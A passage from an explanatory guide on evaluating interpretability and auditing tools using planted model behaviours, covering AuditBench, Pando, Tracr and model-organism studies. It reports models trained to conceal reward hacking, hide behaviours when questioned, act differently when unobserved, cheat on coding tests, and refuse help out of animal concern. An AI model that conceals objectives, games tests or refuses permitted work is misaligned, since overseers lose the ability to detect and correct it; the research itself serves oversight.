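The solution is *f* = 13.9%. The lower limit, where 3 or more false alarms would have a probability of 2.5%, is 1.0%. Specificity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 86.1% to 99.0%. The usual shortcut, 95% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 89.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible values above 100% and leaves out the plausible values between 86.1% and 89.5%.

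The next table applies these figures to 10,000 transcripts, with the same 1% prevalence and 80% sensitivity as before.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.1% (lower end) | 80 | 1,376 | 5.5% |
| 95.0% (estimate) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 99.0% (upper end) | 80 | 99 | 45% |

At the lower end, about one flag in 18 is correct. Even with a perfect result on 60 controls, the lower limit for specificity would be 94.0%, and at that specificity about 12% of flags would be correct. To be confident that at least half the flags are correct, the evaluator would need about 455 controls with no false alarms.

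This calculation assumes that the controls are independent. If the 60 transcripts are ten variations on each of six stories, a tool that misreads one story may flag all ten variations, and the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for any differences between the controls and natural transcripts, and adding more controls of the same kind will narrow it without correcting for them.

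### When a control is too easy

The choice of control can change the conclusion. An evaluator who had used only Heap and colleagues' noise control, without the random networks, would have concluded that high scores reflect learned concepts.

A claim can also remain in doubt after passing every control. In another experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the researchers labelled each autoencoder entry with the next token it was most associated with, and accepted the label if the association was more than four times what the token's overall frequency would predict. This rule rejected all 16 meaningless candidates, which included random directions, scrambled entries and noisy copies of real entries. But rejecting 16 out of 16 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, even if the candidates were independent. The candidates were also easy to reject, since even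 the noisy copies kept little of the original association.

The researchers then removed the most strongly associated entries from the model's activations, one at a time, to see whether this worsened predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. Of the 405 labels they could compare with controls, 45% passed this test. Only 0.5% of the controls, which were similarly active entries with other labels, did. The labels therefore carry real information, but removing a strongly associated entry often doesn't have the expected effect.

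The remaining 55% of labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the removal test can miss real effects. In the two setups where the researchers could validate the test, it detected 90% of directions chosen to affect the token and supported 40% of the labels. Activating entries where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the labels across all four setups.

Negative controls also can't measure sensitivity, the share of real cases a tool detects. A tool that never flags anything passes all of them, and so does one that detects only a model's most obvious suspicions that it is being tested. Measuring sensitivity requires cases where the condition is present, and the most direct way to get them is to plant the condition deliberately.

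## Testing the tool on models with a planted mechanism or behaviour

Researchers can plant a known mechanism by writing a program into a network's weights or by training a network to follow a given circuit. They can also plant only a behaviour by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which means training it further on chosen examples until it behaves in a chosen way. Nobody knows what mechanism fine-tuning produces.

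| | Fixed computation | Fine-tuned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers know | Which components compute what | What the model does, and in which situations |
| Claims they can score | "These components produce the answer" | "This model flatters its users" |
| Claims they can't score | Anything too complex to program, such as suspecting a test | How the model produces the behaviour |
| Typical subject | A small network that does one task | A language model with billions of weights |

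### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both read from and add to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Tracr programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers.

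One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It traces the program as a graph. The tokens lead to a variable called is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, and is_x leads to an average over the positions so far.
2. It lists every value that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
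3. It translates each operation separately. An operation on single tokens, such as computing is_x, becomes an MLP block, and the averaging becomes an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacks the blocks.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

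The finished network has 14 dimensions in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and the running fraction. The first MLP layer computes is_x, the second attention layer computes the fraction, and the remaining two layers do nothing, so an evaluator knows what a tool should report for each layer. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed even before the first MLP layer, because the input dimensions already hold that information. An evaluator can therefore also use the network to check whether a tool mistakes information that was already present for something a layer computed.

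Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, and no two variables share a dimension. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The compressed network had begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the network did, as compiling was meant to ensure. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a tool.

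### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the known circuit but let training set the weights. They usually began with a Tracr model and a new, untrained transformer, and assigned each component of the Tracr model's circuit to a component of the new network. Training then had three goals:

- The network should give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
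- The researchers replace an assigned component's value with its value from a run on another input, and make the same swap in the Tracr model. The two outputs should match, which pushes the component to play its assigned role.
- They make such a swap in a component that has no role. The output should stay the same.

An earlier method used only the first two goals. Gupta and colleagues found networks that satisfied both even though components outside the circuit contributed to the output. With the third goal added, swapping those components had little effect.

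The collection contains 86 networks, and the evaluation concentrates on 16 that passed both swap tests on every validation example. Gupta and colleagues also replaced components' values with averages, and again only components in the circuit mattered. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuit mattered too. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. If the planted circuits do leave out components that matter, a tool could score lower for correctly reporting one of them.

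The models' weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues used the models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did better than all the others except a gradient-based method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here.

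The networks' gradients were very small, possibly because the researchers trained the networks until they passed every swap test. This could explain why two other methods that rely on gradients did badly. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find circuits in these small networks won't find them in large ones. But a method that failed because of the way the circuit was planted might still find circuits in large networks.

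### Comparing known circuits with other scores

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses ordinary language models whose circuits are unknown. One part of the benchmark scores circuit-finding methods on four tasks, by how closely the circuits they find reproduce the model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes. This part also includes one network trained in the InterpBench style on the Mary-and-John task. The researchers know this network's correct circuit, so they could measure directly whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. Some results for that task are below.

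| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance from the model's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, using average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Activation patching scored best on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain this, and a single network with a known circuit is weak evidence. Still, anyone who had seen only the GPT-2 Small scores would have chosen activation patching, and only the known-circuit scores compare a method's answer with the truth.

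The other part of the benchmark tests whether features correspond to variables in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the model's raw neurons. The algorithms are the researchers' hypotheses about ordinary models, not mechanisms planted in them. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved the results on both parts, for example by combining several circuit-finding methods.

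Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of InterpBench circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They compared a standard faithfulness score with how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In one task, when they calculated the faithfulness score by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, the two measures disagreed on 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they instead filled in values from other prompts, the measures disagreed on only 1.1% of comparisons. Some of that improvement is expected, because the answer-matching measure also fills in values from other prompts.

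Researchers have begun to use these networks to test AI agents as well as algorithms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides 84 circuits with 163 labelled components and scores agents on whether they explain what each component does.

### Planting a behaviour instead

Nobody can write a RASP program that makes a model suspect a test, so the closest planted cases come from fine-tuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model to leave out warnings about obvious dangers when told in its instructions that nobody reviews its responses, and to include them otherwise. They trained a matching control model to always include the warnings. They also made four more such pairs with other behaviours. Ten prompting methods meant to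 make a model reveal its habits did not distinguish the altered models from their controls.

For each pair, the researchers know which model has the hidden behaviour and what triggers it. They don't know whether the model represents the fact that nobody is watching or only reacts to certain phrases. A tool that output "it thinks it is unobserved" for the altered model would have picked the right model, but its explanation could still be false. The same would apply to a model trained to behave well whenever its input contains signs of a test.

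In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. For each model, a randomly generated rule determined which one to four facts mattered and how. Researchers can check whether a tool picks out the right facts, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store the rule as it was written.

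When the planted behaviour is harder to describe, researchers often run an exercise called an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential one from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. They gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective, and three teams found it. A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start again with no memory of earlier attempts.

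### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some versions by training them on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model.

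Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. One used only example responses that concealed the behaviour. The other, KTO, also used responses that revealed it as examples of what to avoid, and worked better. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of training models to conceal it gives four models for each behaviour.

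The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

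With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internals. In this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied document openings, and the target model continues each one as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned to hide the planted behaviour. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper model, the three techniques did no better than chat alone.

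Five tools read or changed activations: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The next table shows the average change in success rate when the agent had one of them.

| | Behaviour planted with documents | Behaviour planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples of secrecy only | Up 6.7 points | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Also trained against confessions (KTO) | Down 3.5 points | Down 3.8 points |

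These averages include steering towards honesty, which did badly everywhere, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the most useful of the five. Barez and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which activation oracles also gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

Tools that read internals made a large difference on some models, including one that expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best tools that didn't use internals. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points. An evaluator who used only one of the four groups could therefore have reached very different conclusions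 about reading internals, depending on the group. These results also don't show whether any group resembles a model that developed its behaviour naturally.

### Why useful output may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model saw all of a tool's output at once and guessed the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the answer judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

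Agents don't always use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never tried it.

Tools can also distract the agent. Honesty steering often led models to report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. In another condition, the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. After reading them, it questioned the target model about a third as often as with chat alone and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

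The third reason is that recognising evidence when you know the answer is easier than interpreting it when you don't. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would see these as a good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

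The two kinds of test therefore support different claims. If a tool does well when tested alone but doesn't help the agent, its output contains information that this agent couldn't use but a more capable one might. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the support around a tool, such as the helper model, matters as much as the underlying technique, but may matter less as agents improve. If a tool does badly on both tests, a better agent probably won't help.

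### Confirming that the behaviour took hold

If a model lacks the behaviour it was meant to have, a tool that reports nothing is right, but the evaluator will count this as a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. A model could still pass this check while showing the behaviour only occasionally.

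Kane and colleagues set a stricter standard because they wanted clear cases for their own method. They preregistered two criteria before running the check. The model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the model it was trained from, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

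Seven of the 13 AuditBench models checked met both criteria. Those that failed included the models for flattery, deferring to mistaken users, self-promotion and favouring Russia. A model may fail because the training didn't work, the prompts missed the trigger, or the original model already had the habit, as seems possible for flattery. The models checked were the smaller Qwen3-14B versions, trained on conversations and then with KTO, so the result doesn't show that half of the Llama models are faulty.

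The choice of criteria can greatly change a tool's apparent sensitivity. Suppose a tool finds 6 of 13 planted behaviours, and all 6 are among the 7 that meet the criteria. Its sensitivity is 46% if all 13 count and 86% if only those 7 do. Evaluators should therefore fix the criteria before running the tool, so that they aren't tempted to drop the cases it missed. Strict criteria also favour obvious behaviours, so the 86% would not apply to subtle ones.

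It also helps to check the models for behaviours that nobody meant to plant. After their first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many KTO-trained models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply, because of an error in the training data. In the worst case, 66.3% of responses on a targeted test did this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Without this fix, a tool could have appeared to distinguish the KTO models from others by detecting the bug.

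### Separate development models and blind investigators

Evaluators should adjust a tool's settings, such as its threshold, on cases that they don't score. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for this. These models covered six of the 14 behaviours, planted in both ways, and none had KTO training. However, the reported success rates include those behaviours and models.

In the table above, tools that use internals helped on average in only one group, and six of that group's 14 models were development models. One of the six was the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, on which sparse autoencoders raised the count from 1 to 8. None of the KTO models, on which the tools did worse than chat alone, were used for development. The gains may be real, but ruling out tuning as an explanation would require results for the other eight behaviours alone. Holding out whole behaviours is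 safer, because a setting that suits one model with a behaviour may also suit the other three.

The investigator should not know which behaviours are possible. With people, this means recruiting a new team or keeping the answer secret. With AI agents, it also means checking that the agent's training data didn't include a published list of the behaviours, and keeping some behaviours private. AuditBench has no unaltered models as negative controls, and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses among the agent's ten. Its success rate is therefore a kind of sensitivity for the agent and tool together, and doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

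### Measuring uplift

Even a high success rate is no credit to a tool if the investigator would have done as well without it. Uplift is the difference:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

For the best tool in AuditBench, this difference is 58.0 − 35.5 = 22.5 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for a different task, in which an agent predicts a model's behaviour with or without a tool.

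The comparison is fair only if the investigator without the tool gets everything else, including the chance to ask the model directly. Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to show why. They trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and some to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information about those ten, and predicted the other 90. The table shows the percentage of the 90 it predicted correctly.

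| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's answer when prompted to explain | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision. On the models that explain themselves truthfully, it gave an uplift of 6.4 points, which is large compared with the first row but less than the 8.8 points from asking the model. It was more useful on the other models, where it gave an uplift of about four to five points and asking helped little or made things worse. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing provided no reliable benefit in any column.

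Zhong and colleagues also analysed the tools' scores directly. In one set of models, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, after controlling for which fact it was and its value. For the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, the figure was about 2% or less. So the agent was not ignoring useful information from these two tools, at least in the form the researchers extracted.

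The two investigators should also have the same budget. In AuditBench, the agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, but tool output didn't count towards the limit. A single use of the best tool could return 100 responses from the target model. Some of the 22.5 points may therefore come from seeing more responses, which an agent with only chat could also have seen with a larger budget. *Pando* avoids this problem by using the same ten decisions throughout.

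### Counting independent cases

AuditBench ran each tool 896 times (14 behaviours, four models each, 16 runs per model). These runs are far from independent, because another run on the same model mostly repeats the first result. The 95% margin of error for the 35.5% success rate is therefore wider than the 3 points or so either way that independent runs would give. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs on models that withhold help out of concern for animals, but in 17 of 64 on models that defer to mistaken users.

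A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per behaviour and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same behaviour. As an illustration, if *ρ* were 0.3, the 896 runs would be worth 896 / (1 + 63 × 0.3), or about 45, and the margin of error would be about 14 points. More runs per model would hardly reduce it, while more behaviours would.

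The margin of error for uplift can be smaller, because a behaviour that is hard to find with a tool is often hard to find without it. The evaluator can calculate the uplift for each behaviour separately and treat the results as 14 observations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect, equally likely to do better or worse on each behaviour, would do at least that well about 40% of the time. The tool would have to do better on at least 11 of the 14 for that probability to fall below 5%. This test ignores the size of the gains, so a tool could fail it and still be worth using for the few behaviours that investigators would otherwise miss.

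## Checking whether results on planted cases carry over to natural ones

A tool that detects 80% of planted cases may detect a much smaller share of natural ones, or a larger share, because planting a behaviour can make it unusually easy or hard to detect. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they first try a test on people whose diagnosis is already obvious, and they have measured how much this inflates the test's apparent accuracy.

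### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

A quick way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to give it to a group of people who have the disease and a separate group who are healthy. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, compared studies of this kind with studies of ordinary clinical patients, using 218 evaluations of tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

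diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A useless test has a ratio of 1, and better tests have higher ratios. Studies with separate groups produced ratios 3.0 times as high as the others (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A later analysis of 487 studies estimated that a more extreme design, comparing severe cases with healthy controls, inflated the ratio by a factor of 4.9, but only five studies used that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

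The tool in the earlier illustration, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a ratio of 4 × 19 = 76. If the choice of cases had tripled this ratio, its value on natural transcripts would be about 25. With sensitivity still at 80%, specificity would be 86%. At 1% prevalence, the share of correct flags would fall from 14% to about 6%.

Nobody has measured the corresponding inflation for interpretability tools, so an evaluator can't correct for it by dividing by three. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, the ratio may also barely change when a bias raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse, so it is better to report the two separately.

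The inflation arises because many diseases come in degrees, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the borderline. A study of severe cases and healthy volunteers leaves those people out. This is called spectrum bias, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that takes its cases from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the study's figures, but 50% based on those for the general population.

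A model that shows its planted behaviour in nearly every response is like a patient with severe disease, and an unaltered copy of the original model is like a healthy volunteer. In the running example, the easiest test set would contrast prompts that announce an evaluation with casual chat. The cases people care about are closer to the borderline, such as a transcript in which the model notices that the engineer's affair is suspiciously convenient.

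Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a medical test on a wide range of disease states and reporting how severe the cases were. An evaluator could likewise include announced tests, exam questions, and staged office emails with one implausible detail, and report the method's sensitivity for each. But the subtler the cue, the harder it is to be sure the model detected it.

### Whether an artificial sample behaves like a real one

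A planted case can have the right strength and still differ from natural cases in other ways. Medical laboratories have this problem when they check their instruments with artificial samples, such as blood with a known amount of a metal added. Such a sample is commutable if a given amount of the substance produces the same reading in it as in a patient's blood. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, emphasise that a sample's commutability depends on which pair of measurement methods is being compared, so a sample that is suitable for one pair may be misleading for another.

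*Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) shows how large the effect can be. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and hospitals measure it to diagnose heart attacks. The table shows readings from two commercial tests, in nanograms per millilitre.

| Sample | Access test | Architect test |
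|---|---|---|
| Pooled blood serum from patients | 8.41 | 9.89 |
| Purified human troponin added to serum | 25.80 | 17.11 |
| Commercial control sample | 0.57 | 6.87 |

The two tests nearly agree on patients' serum, but one reads twelve times as high as the other on the commercial sample and lower than the other on the purified protein. Zhang and colleagues compared four tests in all six possible pairs. The patient pools were commutable for all six pairs, the purified protein for two, and the commercial samples for none.

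A ranking of tools on planted models may not hold for natural ones, just as a laboratory's results on an artificial sample may not hold for patients' samples. Laboratories check for this without knowing the true amount of the measured substance in any patient's blood. They run two methods on many patients' samples, work out how the two sets of readings are related, and see whether the artificial sample's readings fit the same relationship.

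An evaluator could borrow this check. For example, a probe's scores and an activation oracle's scores might rise together on natural transcripts, while the oracle scores high and the probe scores low on planted ones. The planted transcripts would then be a poor basis for comparing the two tools. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Linsinger and colleagues note that in one version of the check, almost any artificial sample passes if the patients' readings are scattered widely enough. Also, if the condition the tools are meant to detect is rare, most natural transcripts will lack it, and the relationship between the tools' scores will mainly reflect how they behave when there is nothing to find.

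### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a lot of data about one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave bad advice, concealed a secret word, or preferred cats after training on lists of numbers.

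The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into related words and also used the differences to steer the model. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model began writing about "cozy cat coffee".

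An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The traces were therefore easy to read in text unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this in three fine-tuned models, they took the part of each model's activations that lay along the trace and replaced it with the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much in fine-tuning that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

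Adding unrelated web text to the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated sample for every ten about the planted facts made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. This suggests a tool that reads differences between models will do better on narrowly trained models than on ordinary ones. However, chat training has no single subject for the tool to find, so this result doesn't directly test natural behaviours.

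### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

AuditBench's results also varied with the training method, but some of its models showed their behaviours more strongly than others, and a stronger behaviour may be easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to believe false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines in military contexts, and they planted each behaviour in several ways.

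| Method | How it plants the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning on responses that show the behaviour |
| Documents | Fine-tuning on invented texts that refer to it |
| Preference pairs | Training the finished model to prefer responses that show it |
| Integrated preference pairs | Repeating a stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered to include it |

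They used the first three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving seven versions in all. The preference methods use DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The integrated version is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise naturally, from flaws scattered through a large and varied dataset.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often when given an opportunity. On new prompts, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour elsewhere, and excluded a group of models whose ordinary responses revealed it.

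They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers). In most cases, a tool's results differed substantially between the easiest and hardest versions of the same behaviour. For nearly every behaviour, the integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens was less consistent, and the pattern did not hold for the preference for Italian food.

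The researchers made another set of models by distillation, training a clean model of a different type on answers from a model that already had the behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference pairs only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
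| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the original fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which makes the behaviour easy to notice. A distilled model learns the behaviour from another model's ordinary answers and doesn't pick up that style.

The training data affects how hard a model is to read, even when the method is the same. A second set of submarine models, trained on newly generated data, showed the behaviour as often as the first set but was generally harder to read. Changing only the order of the training examples had little effect, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. However, the researchers tested reordering only on the cake behaviour, which was already hard to read.

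Mixing in unrelated data did not have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour much harder to detect in two, made it much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens, which is closer to their method, showed a moderate tendency in the expected direction. The disagreement may be partly due to the different tools, and partly due to matching the strength of the behaviours, because the behaviours in the earlier models were weaker after mixing.

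All three behaviours are harmless and the models are tiny by current standards, so these success rates shouldn't be applied to large models. But an evaluator using only one of these methods could have reported anything from near failure to a good success rate for activation oracles, depending on which one they used.

### Checking the model for damage

Training can also damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give the example of two cake-baking models from the *Lottery* collection. Both show the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself. They propose comparing every planted model with its original on three criteria:

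- **Behaviour.** The model shows the behaviour when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
- **Capability.** It does about as well as the original on tests of knowledge, such as MMLU, and on MT-Bench, which grades the quality of its conversation.
- **Naturalness.** Another model can't distinguish its written reasoning from the original's, and its activations on unrelated text don't reveal the planted behaviour.

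The check on activations uses nearly the same method as Minder and colleagues, so an evaluator who discards every model that fails the check will also discard the cases that a tool based on that method is best at detecting. Discarding these models makes sense if the traces the check finds come only from the way researchers plant behaviours. If natural behaviours leave similar traces, discarding the models would make a useful tool look worse than it is.

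#### Two collections re-examined

Wang and colleagues first applied their criteria to *Pando*, the collection of models with hidden decision rules. They used DPO to retrain 80 of the models that decide, without giving an explanation, whether to buy a car, each from the same starting point. The original versions averaged 86% of the starting model's conversation score and 47% of the maximum score for natural reasoning, and retraining improved both.

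They then ran nine interpretability tools on the old and new versions. The logit lens's accuracy tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversation scores improved most. Changes in those scores accounted for about 25% of the variance in the change in accuracy. Damage to the original models may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from the logit lens on them.

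Across 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens again worked better on those closer to the original. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with knowledge, 0.61 with conversation quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.58 correlation would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The uncertainty is larger than that because the models have only three behaviours between them.

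#### Biased medical models

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained models to give biased answers to medical questions. The models favoured rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. Only 163 of the 603 versions showed the bias often enough when the relevant detail was present and rarely enough when it was absent.

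The relationship between damage and readability depended on the bias. Among the models with the racial bias, those with better medical knowledge had more bias-related words in their Jacobian lens output (correlation 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, models with better conversation scores had fewer such words (−0.40). These were the most notable of 90 correlations, so they may overstate the typical strength of the relationship. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a less damaged model is always easier to read.

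#### Advice on training

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

final weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights,

where *q* is between 0 and 1. In one model that favoured aggressive treatment for the young, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 did not reduce the rate of biased answers. Below that, the behaviour eventually became too rare, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning continued to recover. An evaluator can therefore try several values and keep one that preserves the behaviour with less damage.

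Their advice on mixing in other data conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend adding as much as the behaviour can tolerate. In the medical models, adding chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Even without mixing, the medical models had almost no readable traces in their activations, so there was little for mixing to remove. It seems best to check for traces first, and to mix in other data only if there are some.

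### Is realistic training easier or harder to read?

The two 2026 papers measured different things, though their findings seem to conflict. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made behaviours harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens often worked better on models closer to the original.

| | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
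|---|---|---|
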